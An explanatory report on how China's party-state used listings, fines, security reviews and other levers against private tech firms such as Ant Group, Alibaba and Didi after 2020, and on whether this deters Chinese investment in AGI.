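# How the Chinese party-state controls private AI firms after the 2020–2022 platform crackdown, and whether that deters investment in AGI

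## How the Chinese party-state and private technology firms depend on each other

China's best-known internet companies are private firms, including Alibaba in online shopping, Tencent in messaging and games, and ByteDance, which created TikTok. They operate under the party-state, which consists of the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. In the platform crackdown, between November 2020 and 2022, the party-state fined and investigated these firms, blocked stock listings and imposed new rules, which cut the firms' market value by more than $1 trillion. From 2023 it courted them again. Several of them, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, now build advanced AI models, so their relationship with the party-state affects how much they will invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

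The leadership cannot easily do without private firms. They account for most of the country's economic activity, and the party relies on them for innovation and advanced manufacturing, according to China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*. Reddy (2025) argued in *Xi Jinping's Meeting with Private Tech Entrepreneurs* that China's technical advances have come more from private incentives than from central planning, and that state-owned enterprises, by contrast, innovate little despite heavy subsidies.

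The firms owe some of their size to official help. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang noted in The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that regulators let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies for over a decade with little scrutiny. The big platforms also settle most disputes between their own buyers and sellers, and Chinese courts have spent heavily to support them when claims are hard to enforce. But the dependence is unequal. Zhang observed that any negative policy signal can send technology shares down sharply, because investors doubt that a firm can resist the government.

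### From the crackdown to 2026

In November 2020 the authorities blocked the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate. In April 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the competition regulator, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for making merchants choose between its site and its rivals'. In July the authorities opened an investigation of the ride-hailing firm Didi and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and in August they tightly limited children's gaming. In October SAMR fined Meituan, a delivery platform, $534 million over exclusivity agreements. In January 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *Where does China’s digital economy go from here*, nine government bodies published a joint document on the "healthy and sustainable" development of platforms. Official attitudes softened in 2023, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, received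 leading private entrepreneurs at a symposium. But enforcement continued. In September 2025 regulators summoned platforms belonging to ByteDance and Alibaba over their content, and in 2026 the authorities ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to undo its purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

The tutoring ban went further than the other measures of 2021 because it took the profit out of a whole industry at once. The general offices of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it jointly on July 24, effective the same day. WilmerHale's *China Releases “Double Reduction” Policy in Education Sector* (2021) summarises the terms. Local authorities would approve no new companies teaching school subjects to children of compulsory school age. Existing ones had to become non-profit organisations, could not raise money on capital markets, and could not teach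 those subjects at weekends or in school holidays. Foreign investors were barred from the sector. Tutoring firms stood to lose their main source of income even if they had broken no rules, and shares in New Oriental, TAL Education and other overseas-listed tutoring companies plummeted. The stated aims were to relieve pupils and parents and to reduce inequality, though WilmerHale thought the government also wanted to keep out foreign content and unapproved curricula. Some firms had already begun moving their school-subject classes into separate non-profit schools to protect the rest of their business.

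The gaming limits did not shut down the industry, but they cut most of the time children could spend playing online. Rules from 2019 had allowed minors an hour and a half of online play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021) reported that a notice of August 30, 2021 let companies serve minors only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and official holidays, and required them to turn away anyone who did not log in under a real identity. Earlier that month, a state newspaper had called games "mental opium". Gaming companies lost nearly 300 billion yuan in market value, and the paper reissued the article the same day without the phrase. The article had no legal force, so the reaction to it is a good example of the sensitivity to signals that Zhang described.

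### The official vocabulary

Officials justified much of this with two phrases. One, the "disorderly expansion of capital", dates from a December 2020 meeting of the Politburo, the small body at the top of the party. The South China Morning Post noted that the Politburo had never before singled out the expansion of capital, and cited the closure of thousands of peer-to-peer lending sites and the fall of Danke, an online rental platform, as examples of the risks. China Policy's *disorderly expansion of capital* calls the phrase a euphemism for "high-risk", applied to firms whose scale stifles innovation, harms consumers and gives them influence over public opinion through social media subsidiaries. According to the same paper, the party's discipline officials had redirected the warning from entrepreneurs to senior party cadres by October 2022.

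In a December 2021 speech, *The Correct Understanding of Major Theoretical and Practical Problems of China’s Development*, Xi (2022) blamed the disorder partly on weak supervision and proposed "traffic lights" for capital. He said the aim was to keep capital orderly, and that it still had a useful function in production. He did not say how large a firm could grow before its growth became disorderly, so officials have considerable discretion and founders have to guess where the limit is.

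"Common prosperity" is the broader goal of narrowing gaps in income and wealth. In *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, a speech given in August 2021, Xi (2022) set a goal of basically achieving it by the middle of the century. He rejected equal incomes for all, but wanted the state to adjust "excessive" incomes and encourage rich people and companies to give more back to society. He tied common prosperity to firm opposition to disorderly expansion, and called for stronger antitrust supervision and lists of sensitive fields with restricted entry. In the next sentence he called for energising entrepreneurs, so private businesses could read the passage as both a threat and a reassurance.

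### Who can act on a private firm

Party bodies set the direction. In March 2021 Xi chaired a meeting of the party's top financial and economic committee that ordered regulators to step up oversight of internet companies, as Huang (2021), in *China President Xi Jinping singles out ‘platform’ companies in sign tech crackdown*, reported. Ministries and agencies then do most of the work on individual firms:

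- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and answers to a party commission on cybersecurity.
- SAMR enforces competition law, including the rules on mergers.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans economic development. Together with the Ministry of Commerce it also heads the office that reviews foreign investment on security grounds.
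- The central bank and the regulators of banking, insurance, securities and foreign exchange supervise financial businesses and share sales.

Other agencies have power over a single industry, as the press and publication regulator does over games. Local governments also grant many of the permits and carry out central policy. Draft rules in DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* would give jurisdiction to the cyberspace office in the place of a violation, defined broadly enough to include the location of a platform's founder, managers or users. Under that definition, many offices could have jurisdiction over a national platform.

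### Summonses, rectification orders and security reviews

A summons is a meeting at which officials tell a firm's managers what they object to. It may be the only action regulators take, or the first of several. Four financial regulators summoned Ant in December 2020 and criticised its governance and its treatment of rivals and customers. They made five demands and told Ant to draw up its own plan and timetable for meeting them, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. Regulators still use summonses routinely. Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba's Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025) reported that the CAC's penalties in the September 2025 cases against those platforms included disciplinary action against the staff responsible.

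A rectification order obliges a firm to change its business until regulators are satisfied. In April 2021, SAMR, the cyberspace regulator and the tax administration met 34 platform companies and gave them one month to find and correct their own problems, according to SHINE's *Chinese regulators urge platform enterprises to rectify problems*. Regulators promised to punish any illegal conduct that remained after the deadline. A firm in that position has to guess how much to confess and change, so it may do more than any written rule requires.

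Two Chinese security reviews matter here, and both follow a written procedure that can end in a veto. The table draws on translations of the rules in *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (Creemers and Webster, 2022) and *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (Baker McKenzie, 2020).

| | Cybersecurity review | Foreign investment security review |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | CAC | NDRC, with the Ministry of Commerce |
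| Typical trigger | A foreign listing by a platform with personal data on more than 1 million users | A foreign investor gaining control of a firm in a sensitive sector |
| Decision on whether to review | 10 working days | 15 working days |
| Ordinary stage | 30 working days, or 45 in complex cases, then 15 for other agencies to comment | 30 working days |
| Special stage | 90 working days, extendable | 60 working days, extendable |

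A cybersecurity review that goes through every stage can last 160 working days, not counting any extension of the special stage or the time a firm takes to supply extra documents. A review enters the special stage when the agencies disagree, and the party's cybersecurity commission must then approve the result. The agencies can also start a review themselves, with the commission's approval, if they think a firm's data handling could affect national security.

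Under the investment rules, parties to a declared deal must wait for the office's decision. Parties that have already completed a deal the office prohibits must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier state of affairs, so closing quickly does not protect a buyer. "Control" includes holdings below 50% that give the investor major influence over a firm's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Any company or member of the public may propose a review.

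### The variable interest entity

Many Chinese internet firms carry a further weakness in their legal structure. China restricts foreign ownership in sectors such as telecommunications services, media and education. From the US listing of the internet portal Sina some two decades before the crackdown, firms in those sectors got round the restriction with a variable interest entity (VIE), in which foreign investors hold an offshore company that controls the Chinese business by contract instead of ownership. It works like this:

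1. A holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, sells shares to foreign investors.
2. The holding company sets up a subsidiary in China and owns all of it.
3. A separate company with only Chinese owners holds the restricted licences and runs the actual business.
4. The subsidiary signs contracts with that company, typically powers of attorney, pledges of its shares and exclusive service agreements. These give the offshore company control of the business and a claim on its profits.

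American accounting rules let the holding company report the Chinese firm's results as its own, so the two look like one company, but the holding company's shareholders own no part of the Chinese firm. *U.S.-Listed Companies Operating Chinese Businesses Through a VIE Structure*, a staff bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that the Chinese government has never approved the structure and could find the contracts illegal at any time without notice. Investors would probably have to pursue any dispute in China, and the Chinese firm's owners may have interests that differ from theirs.

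The law firm WilmerHale was less worried. The tutoring ban forbade foreign investors to use VIEs in that one industry, which the firm took as a sign that the government recognised the structure elsewhere. It expected the status quo to hold, at least in the near term. The two readings are compatible, because officials have tolerated VIEs for years but showed in July 2021 that they can withdraw that tolerance from one industry overnight while leaving the others alone. The ambiguity helped firms grow, but it also made their access to foreign capital depend on official goodwill. Zhang explained that the Ministry of Commerce avoided examining mergers by VIE companies because their legal status was uncertain.

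### Five kinds of leverage

Leverage here means any way the party-state can change what a private firm does, whether or not the party-state uses that power. The main forms fall into five groups.

- Approval of listings and deals. Officials can stop a share sale or a takeover, and a delay is sometimes enough.
- Fines and investigations. An investigation can do damage long before any penalty, since customers and investors react to the news.
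- Equity stakes. A golden share is a small state holding, usually about 1%, that carries rights such as a board seat or a veto. Zhang said such stakes in key subsidiaries give the government more control over content moderation and other business decisions.
- Party units. A party committee inside a firm consists of employees who are party members; smaller units are called branches.
- Control over people and technology leaving China. This covers staff who want to travel or move abroad, and exports of data, software and know-how.

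Fines and blocked deals are public, and their cost shows up in share prices. The party-state's influence through golden shares and party units is constant, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a firm made a particular decision on its own. Controls on leaving China matter because relocating would otherwise be the obvious way to escape the other controls.

### Two claims about investment in AGI

According to the deterrence claim, fear of the party-state makes Chinese firms and investors avoid very large investments in AGI. A lab close to AGI would have the size and influence that officials warn about when they discuss capital, so its founders might prefer to keep it small, or its backers might expect the state to take the gains. According to the bending claim, the party-state relaxes its control of private firms when growth or technological rivalry requires it. If so, a lab that the leadership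 needs could expect lenient treatment.

Zhang judged that the crackdown severely damaged investor confidence and reduced investment in consumer technology. She also thought regulators were being lenient on AI to give Chinese firms an advantage over American and European ones. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024), introducing Zhang's book *High Wire*, described investors moving from consumer businesses into the technologies China needs to match the United States. This complicates the claim that the crackdown deters investment in AGI, because advanced AI may well be one of those technologies.

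Showing that state control deters investment requires cases in which a firm could have spent more but held back out of fear. Low spending by Chinese labs is not enough, because a shortage of chips, revenue or capital would have the same effect. It is also hard to tell whether the party-state has relaxed its control or only changed its methods, for instance by imposing fewer fines while taking more shareholdings. Reddy doubted that even the 2025 symposium marked a softening, because Xi's demands of business matched the goals behind the crackdown.

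Zhang described Chinese regulation as repeated cycles of easing and tightening, and warned that a lax approach to AI could lead to a regulatory crisis later, because information moves slowly up the hierarchy and regulators tend to act only once a problem is serious. If AGI requires data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, a private lab has to commit the money years before it earns any of it back. Investors will give less weight to today's leniency, even if it is sincere, if they expect regulation to tighten within that time. They have much less reason to do so if they expect rivalry with the United States to keep regulators lenient for the life of the project.

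## The suspension of Ant Group's share sale

The platform crackdown began with Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. Alibaba set up the business in 2004 as its payments arm, later separated it and still owns a third of it (Shi, *Ant Group's Quiet Return*, 2026). By 2020 Ant also sold loans, insurance and investments to Alipay's roughly one billion users, and it was preparing the largest share sale in history. The Shanghai Stock Exchange stopped the sale two days before trading was due to start.

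### From the filing to the halt

Ant applied to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on August 25, 2020, and officials approved both listings within two months. South China Morning Post's *How an avalanche of rules buried Ant Group’s US$39.5 billion stock sale* gives the dates. The listing committee of the Star Market, Shanghai's board for technology firms, approved the sale on September 18. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) cleared the Hong Kong listing on October 19 and registered the Shanghai one on October 21. Meanwhile, other regulators were tightening their rules. On September 11 the central bank issued rules that would require groups like Ant to obtain a licence as a financial holding company, and on September 16 the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC) limited how much microloan companies could borrow.

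Ant offered 1.67 billion shares in Hong Kong at HK$80 each, according to its prospectus, Ant Group's *H Share IPO*, and the same number in Shanghai. At the Hong Kong price the two offerings come to about $34.5 billion, and an option to sell extra shares could have taken the total to $39.5 billion. The Shanghai shares made up about 5.5% of the enlarged company, according to FX News Group's *Ant Group estimates H Share IPO proceeds to be around HK$131.99bn*. That puts the value of the whole company at about $313 billion. (The South China Morning Post's figure of $359 billion does not fit these share numbers.)

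On October 24, the day after Ant settled the price, its co-founder Jack Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. Ma had retired as Alibaba's chairman but controlled 50.5% of Ant's votes. China's vice-president, Wang Qishan, had just warned the conference about systemic risk. In an unofficial translation published by the blog Interconnected, Ma said systemic risk was not China's problem, because its financial sector "basically doesn't have a system". He called the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, "more like a seniors club". He said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral when they should judge borrowers by data. He also complained that regulators kept their departments free of risk while the whole economy became riskier. He quoted Xi twice to support his case.

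Accounts of the public reaction differ. Mowbray (2020), in *Trending in China*, described applause on social media, while Rui Ma and Lu, who write a newsletter on Chinese technology, thought the response was more negative than positive.

Officials responded within ten days. On October 31 the Financial Stability and Development Committee, which coordinated the financial regulators under Vice-Premier Liu He, called for innovation but also stronger regulation. On November 2 a CBIRC official published an article that named Ant's loan products and compared them to credit cards. The same day the central bank, the CBIRC, the CSRC and the foreign exchange regulator summoned Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu. The central bank and the CBIRC also released draft rules on online microlending.

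The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing on November 3. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the exchange gave two reasons: the regulators' interview with Ma and the two executives, and a change in financial technology regulation, which Ant had itself reported. The exchange concluded that Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing or disclosure. It cited one article of the registration rules and one of its own listing rules, but did not say which condition Ant might not meet.

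Ant then suspended the Hong Kong half, although neither offering formally depended on the other. Its notice, *Suspension of the H Share Listing*, repeated the exchange's reasons. On November 5 Ant and its underwriters called off the Shanghai offering and promised refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange said in its *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) that this was the issuer's own decision, which it respected. Formally, then, the exchange only postponed the listing, and Ant cancelled the sale. Small investors had bid $3 trillion for the shares, according to *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020).

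### Who funded the loans and who bore the losses

Lending was Ant's largest business. Its two consumer products were Huabei ("just spend"), which worked like a credit card, and Jiebei ("just borrow"), which made small cash loans. About 500 million people used them in the year to June 2020. Caixin's *Ant’s IPO Filings Reveal Scope and Momentum of Payment Giant’s Business* (2020) reported that revenue from credit grew 59.5% in the first half of 2020, to 28.6 billion yuan. That was about 39% of Ant's total revenue.

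Ant supplied very little of the money lent through its platform. Consumer loans outstanding there came to 1.73 trillion yuan in June 2020, according to The Standard's *Focus on lending*. Ninety-eight per cent of this money came from about 100 partner institutions, mostly banks, and from investors who bought securities backed by the loans. Ant gave neither group a guarantee against losses. It found the borrowers, assessed them and charged the banks a fee.

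Suppose a customer borrowed 10,000 yuan through Ant and a partner bank and repaid nothing. The first column of figures shows the result if Ant had funded its usual 2% of the loan. The second shows the result under the draft rules of November 2, which required the microlender to fund at least 30% of any joint loan.

| | Ant funds 2% | Ant funds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ant's money in the loan, and its loss | 200 yuan | 3,000 yuan |
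| The bank's money in the loan, and its loss | 9,800 yuan | 7,000 yuan |
| Least equity Ant would need for its share | about 33 yuan | 500 yuan |

The last row follows from limits on borrowing. A microlender could raise up to one times its net assets in bank and shareholder loans, and up to four times its net assets by selling bonds and loan-backed securities. Each yuan of its own capital could therefore support at most six yuan of lending. The calculation changed because of the 30% share, not these limits. *金融科技视点（二十）* (宛, 朱 and colleagues, 2020), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, pointed out that the CBIRC had already set the limits in September.

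A 30% share of all 1.73 trillion yuan of consumer loans is 519 billion yuan. If Ant borrowed as much as the rules allowed, it would have needed about 87 billion yuan ($13 billion) of equity to fund that share, compared with less than 6 billion yuan for a 2% share. This assumes that every loan on the platform counted as a joint loan. Ant's executives did not know whether the rule covered all of them, and contacted regulators to find out. Rui Ma and Lu cited Chinese analysts who expected a capital shortfall of at least $20 billion. On either figure, Ant would have had to put more than a third of its share sale proceeds into its loan business just to keep that business at its existing size.

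The draft also barred online microlenders from operating outside their home province without the CBIRC's approval, and required those operating nationally to have 5 billion yuan of paid-in capital. One investor could control only one such national lender. Ant ran Huabei and Jiebei through two companies in Chongqing, so it would have had to merge them or give one up. The draft capped personal loans at 300,000 yuan or a third of the borrower's average annual income, whichever was lower.

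The lawyers read the draft as giving existing lenders a year to meet most requirements and three years to meet those on national business, so it did not threaten Ant with sudden failure. But it changed the business that investors were buying into. Ant's offer price was about 154 times its earnings, a multiple 22 times the average for bank stocks, according to a broker's note cited in Caixin's *What You Need to Know About Ant Group's Suspended IPO* (2021). Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a lender that had to hold capital much as a bank does. If the sale had gone ahead on the old prospectus, they would have bought shares on outdated information. That is a reasonable ground for a delay, even though the regulators themselves had made the prospectus out of date the day before.

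China Justice Observer's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (2020) lists the draft as not in force, but the CBIRC introduced the draft's main provision through a notice to commercial banks in early 2021. The notice required the banks' partners to supply at least 30% of every joint online loan, as 谭 reported in *互联网贷款监管加码,将结清跨地经营存量,严禁关键环节外包*. The notice also limited a bank's loans with any one partner to a quarter of the bank's core capital.

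### Why the authorities acted

Financial risk is the explanation for the suspension with the most support in public documents. In December 2017, the central bank included Ant in a trial of supervision for financial holding companies. In September 2020, a month before Ma's speech, the CBIRC issued a guideline on joint lending after finding problems in a market that had reached 2 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *China’s Banking Regulator Cracks Down on Fintech-Fueled Joint Lending* (2020). Regulators had reason to worry about a company that earned fees on every loan and lost almost nothing when a loan failed. Ji Shaofeng, a microlending expert, estimated that the loans Ant arranged came to more than 60 times its net assets.

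Ant had once supported more lending with each dollar of its capital. According to Rui Ma and Lu's summary of a speech by Huang Qifan, the former mayor of Chongqing, Ant started with about $400 million of capital and borrowed roughly twice as much from banks, which gave it some $1.2 billion to lend. It then sold the loans to investors as securities, lent out the proceeds and sold those loans too. The rules limited how much Ant could borrow at one time but not how often it could repeat the cycle, because regulators had assumed that lending out the money would take months. Ant did it in days, and after about 40 rounds it had made some $50 billion of loans. Regulators closed this loophole in 2018, so it cannot explain why they acted in November 2020.

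Financial risk explains the rules much better than it explains the date of the suspension. The CSRC registered the sale on October 21 with a prospectus that disclosed who funded the loans, and Ant's lending did not become more dangerous in the following thirteen days.

Jack Ma's speech could explain the timing. Elegant and Chandler cited a Reuters report that it had angered senior officials and prompted new investigations of Ant. People close to the regulators told Caixin that the regulators had published the draft rules in response to the speech, and denied that Ma had known the rules were coming. Rui Ma and Lu were inclined to believe he had. Many of the investors, entrepreneurs and others they asked saw the speech as a last attempt to sway public opinion, and none thought the authorities had stopped the sale to humble Jack Ma. All of this rests on unnamed sources, and neither the exchange's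 decision nor Ant's notice mentions the speech. The draft also runs to more than 35 articles and covers some 250 lenders, which would be hard to write from nothing in nine days. More likely, officials had most of it ready, and the speech led them to publish it before the listing instead of after.

A third account concerns who stood to profit from the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2021 that officials had looked into Ant's shareholders and found that people linked to political families that could challenge Xi held stakes through opaque investment vehicles. If so, the halt denied his possible rivals a large profit. The public record neither confirms nor rules this out. Ant's known backers included BlackRock, Carlyle and two Singaporean state funds, and Chinese state investors such as China Life had bought in as early as 2015, according to the *Ant Group* entry in the online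 encyclopedia Cliffipedia. The halt therefore cost the Chinese state money as well. But a list of funds does not show who ultimately owns them, and no regulator has published the findings of such an inquiry.

Some observers saw the intervention as a way to protect the state banks. Ant would have been worth more than the largest of them, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The South China Morning Post reported that regulators told Ma on November 2 that financial stability and the protection of traditional lenders would come before wider access to credit. The Han Kun lawyers also expected banks to take over business that microlenders lost. But many banks were Ant's partners and earned interest on loans to customers it sent them. On November 5 the CBIRC denied that it was telling banks to stop lending through Alipay, and said it supported their cooperation with Ant. Its 2021 notice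 also restricted the banks' role in joint lending. The public documents show that banks could gain from the rules, but that is weak evidence that anyone wrote them for that purpose.

Concern about risk probably produced the rules, and the speech probably determined when they appeared. The claim about shareholders is the hardest to test and would matter most if true. Technology founders can stay out of lending and avoid insulting regulators in public, but they have much less control over who holds shares in their investors' funds, and none over how the leadership regards those people.

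### The restructuring, Alibaba's fine and Ma's loss of control

In December 2020 the financial regulators ordered Ant to return to its origins as a payment company and to overhaul its lending, insurance and wealth management. Ant spent more than two years making these changes. It moved its Huabei and Jiebei loans into a new consumer finance company, founded in June 2021, in which it holds 50%, according to Caixin's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps Into Bond Market* (2025). The new company is a licensed lender with its own capital. Ant itself reorganised as a financial holding company, which is supervised by the central bank and must meet minimum capital requirements. Ivy Yang, a former public relations adviser to Ant, told Shi that the restructuring broke the loop between payments, loans and investments that had let Ant lend on a bank's scale at a technology company's profit margins.

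In December 2020 SAMR opened a case against Alibaba under a different law from the one used against Ant. In its penalty decision of April 10, 2021, it found that Alibaba had abused a dominant position in online retail since 2015 by stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law then in force barred a dominant firm from making its trading partners deal only with it without a valid reason. The law allowed a fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. SAMR fined Alibaba 4% of its 2019 sales in China, or 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The maximum would have been about 45.6 billion yuan. Unlike the halt of Ant's listing, this case had a named offence, a finding and a formula for the penalty.

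Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. He had controlled just over half of its shares through a company that directed the two partnerships holding them. He, other founders, managers and employees now vote separately, and no one controls Ant. Ma kept 6.2%, according to Shi. Ant presented the change as an improvement in its governance. The change also delayed any new attempt to list, because exchanges require a waiting period after a change of control. Hong Kong's waiting period had ended by May 2025, according to Caixin's *Ant Group Has Passed Hong Kong IPO Waiting Period* (2025).

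In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan, about $1 billion. They fined Tencent and its payments subsidiary 2.99 billion yuan at the same time. Shi took the two penalties as the sign that the crackdown was over.

### What the halt cost shareholders

By a rough estimate, Ant's existing owners had lost $200 billion by 2023, or 72% of what their shares were worth at the offer price. That price valued Ant at $313 billion, including the $34.5 billion that buyers of new shares would have paid in, so the existing shares were worth about $279 billion. In 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the whole company at about $79 billion. Alibaba owned a third of Ant, so its part of the loss was about $67 billion.

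This overstates the effect of the halt alone. Ant's shares never traded at HK$80, and a company buying back unlisted stock may pay less than investors would on an open market. Regulators could also have imposed the same restructuring on a listed Ant. Other Chinese internet shares fell heavily in these years. If Ant would have lost half its value in any case, the loss specific to Ant would be about $60 billion.

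Alibaba's share price is a quicker measure of how investors reacted. By Elegant and Chandler's figures, the company's market value fell by $87 billion in the days around the halt, from $840 billion to about $753 billion. Alibaba's entire stake in Ant was worth about $93 billion at the offer price. Few investors can have thought Ant was now nearly worthless, so they were probably also marking down Alibaba's own business because they expected the authorities to target it next.

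By any of these estimates, the new rules and the missed share sale cost shareholders far more than the July 2023 fine, although neither was formally a penalty.

### Ant and its AI work in 2026

Ant Group is still unlisted. Its Singapore-based international business, which it separated in 2024, raised about $1.2 billion in July 2026 and may list in Hong Kong, according to Caixin's *Ant International Bags $1.2 Billion Ahead of Potential Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Shi put the business's possible value at more than $10 billion, a small fraction of the value expected for the whole group in 2020.

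Ant's profits have recovered unevenly. They fell 91% in the quarter to September 2025, partly because of spending on AI and health care, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they rose about 17% from a year earlier, to roughly 15.2 billion yuan. Sina's *蚂蚁集团上半年利润增17%，继续加码AI* (2026), which derived that figure from Alibaba's accounts, attributed the rise mainly to gains in the value of investments.

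Ant has put much of its money into AI. It spent a record 35 billion yuan (about $5 billion) on research and development in 2025, up from 21.2 billion yuan in 2023, according to The Standard's *Ant Group logs record 35 billion yuan in R&D in 2025*. Not all of this went to AI, but large language models were one of the main items. Anyone can download Ant's Ling models, and in February 2026 the company released a version with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Zennon Kapron, a financial technology consultant whom Shi interviewed, said Ant had learned to train such models on Chinese chips.

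Most of Ant's products use AI to carry out transactions. In June 2026 Ant rebuilt Alipay around an agent that can order coffee or buy a mutual fund on a user's behalf. In September it merged three divisions to speed up this work, as ChinaTechNews' *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action* (2026) reported. A month before the merger it launched a model tuned for finance, described in TechNode's *Ant Group launches finance-tuned Ling model, plans to open-source it next week* (2026). Yang said that Ant wanted to dominate AI-driven payments rather than beat the leading Chinese models on benchmarks.

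Beijing still sets the limits of Ant's financial business. In October 2025 Ant was preparing to apply in Hong Kong for a licence to issue a stablecoin, a digital token tied to an ordinary currency. A directive from Beijing stopped the work within days.

Ant's history counts against the deterrence claim. Few firms suffered more in the crackdown, yet Ant raised its research spending by about 65% in the two years after its fine. Yang attributed the increase to regulators capping Ant's growth in finance, which left AI as its only unconstrained prospect. On that account, control of one industry pushed capital into another that the leadership favoured. But Ant's $5 billion a year for all research is far below the cost of the largest AI projects, and the money has to come from its payments and finance businesses. The cancelled sale would have raised more than six times that amount. Even after setting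 aside the capital that the new lending rules required, Ant would have had billions of dollars more to invest. The halt may therefore have held back Ant's AI work by leaving it with less money, whether or not it made managers afraid to invest.

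## The investigation of Didi after its New York listing

Didi, which runs China's largest ride-hailing service, sold shares in New York on June 30, 2021. The CAC had no formal power to block a foreign listing, and it began investigating Didi two days later, after investors had bought their shares. Ant's investors had got their money back because regulators stopped its sale before trading began, nearly eight months before Didi's listing.

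### The listing

Didi handled 88% of China's ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2020, according to *How Didi’s data debacle doomed China’s love affair with Wall Street* (Chandler, McGregor and Barrett, 2021). It had lost money in each of the previous three years, and early backers such as SoftBank and Uber wanted a chance to sell their shares. In mid-2020 Didi considered listing in Hong Kong. Caixin's *How Didi’s Rush to Raise Funds in U.S. Backfired* (2021) reported that Didi dropped the plan because it feared closer scrutiny there of its unlicensed vehicles and drivers, and that the CSRC, China's securities regulator, did not support it either.

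A New York listing looked easier because Didi's offshore parent controlled the Chinese business through variable interest entity (VIE) contracts, and companies with that structure did not normally need Chinese approval to list in the United States. Didi warned in its prospectus that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) might decide that it did need approval.

In April 2021 Didi filed confidentially to list in New York, days after regulators had given it and 33 other platforms a month to correct their own problems. As precautions, it kept its grocery group-buying business out of the listed company, held no bell-ringing ceremony and told staff not to discuss the share sale on social media. SoftBank, which owned 21.5%, also gave up its board seat because regulators were uneasy about large foreign shareholders. Didi sold 317 million shares at $14 each and raised $4.4 billion, the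 most by any Chinese company in New York since Alibaba in 2014. At the end of the first day of trading, the market valued Didi at about $68 billion.

### What regulators had told Didi

Weeks before the listing, the CAC suggested that Didi delay it and check its network security, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Euronews (2021). Sources told the Taipei Times (2021) that the CAC first made such a request about three months before the paper's early July report. South China Morning Post's *China’s regulators suspect Didi’s US listing was ‘deliberate act of deceit’* described meetings in Beijing that left no written record. The CAC regards such meetings as a formal way to give instructions. On this account, Didi misjudged how firm the instruction was.

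A source close to the regulators told Caixin that the regulators had approved the listing "in principle" but wanted Didi to resolve data security issues first. A lawyer close to Didi told Caixin that no investment bank would have taken the deal without some sign of approval from the CSRC. Both accounts could be true, since the CSRC may have accepted a listing that the CAC still wanted to postpone. Didi said it never received an explicit warning and did not know a review was coming.

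These accounts come from unnamed sources, some of whom had reason to blame Didi. But they agree that officials raised the issue of data security before the share sale, and none describes a written order to stop. Didi probably heard a warning and decided it could proceed without breaking any rule.

Didi also had strong reasons to proceed with the listing. Senior managers had received $3 billion in stock options before it. Thomas Gatley, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, told Chandler and colleagues that Didi feared a delayed listing would never happen. That fear was reasonable, because Ant's share sale had still not resumed.

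### From the review to the fine

On July 2 the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office announced its review and said that Didi would stop registering new users until the review ended. On July 4 the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and on July 9 it extended the order to 25 other Didi apps. Didi's service also disappeared from WeChat and Alipay, although their owners, Tencent and Alibaba, both held Didi shares. People who already had the app could still order rides. Didi's share price fell about 5% on July 2 and another 25% on the next trading day.

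In November 2021 regulators asked Didi to leave the New York exchange, according to people quoted by Fortune (2021). Its shares were then trading at $8.11, 42% below the offer price. Didi announced in December that it would delist and did so in June 2022, before it knew what its penalty would be.

The CAC announced the penalty on July 21, 2022. It fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, translated the decision and an accompanying statement. The CAC listed 16 violations in eight groups, involving 64.709 billion pieces of personal information:

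| What the CAC said Didi had done | Pieces of information |
|---|---|
| Analysed passengers' travel intentions, home cities and trips away without clearly telling them | 55.8 billion |
| Collected clipboard contents and lists of installed apps | 8.3 billion |
| Collected passengers' faces, ages, occupations, family ties, and home and work addresses | 331 million |
| Collected precise locations, for example while the app ran in the background | 167 million |
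| Collected drivers' education records and stored their identity numbers unencrypted | 58 million |
| Collected screenshots from users' photo albums | 12 million |
| Repeatedly demanded irrelevant telephone permissions | no count given |
| Failed to explain clearly 19 purposes for which it handled data | no count given |

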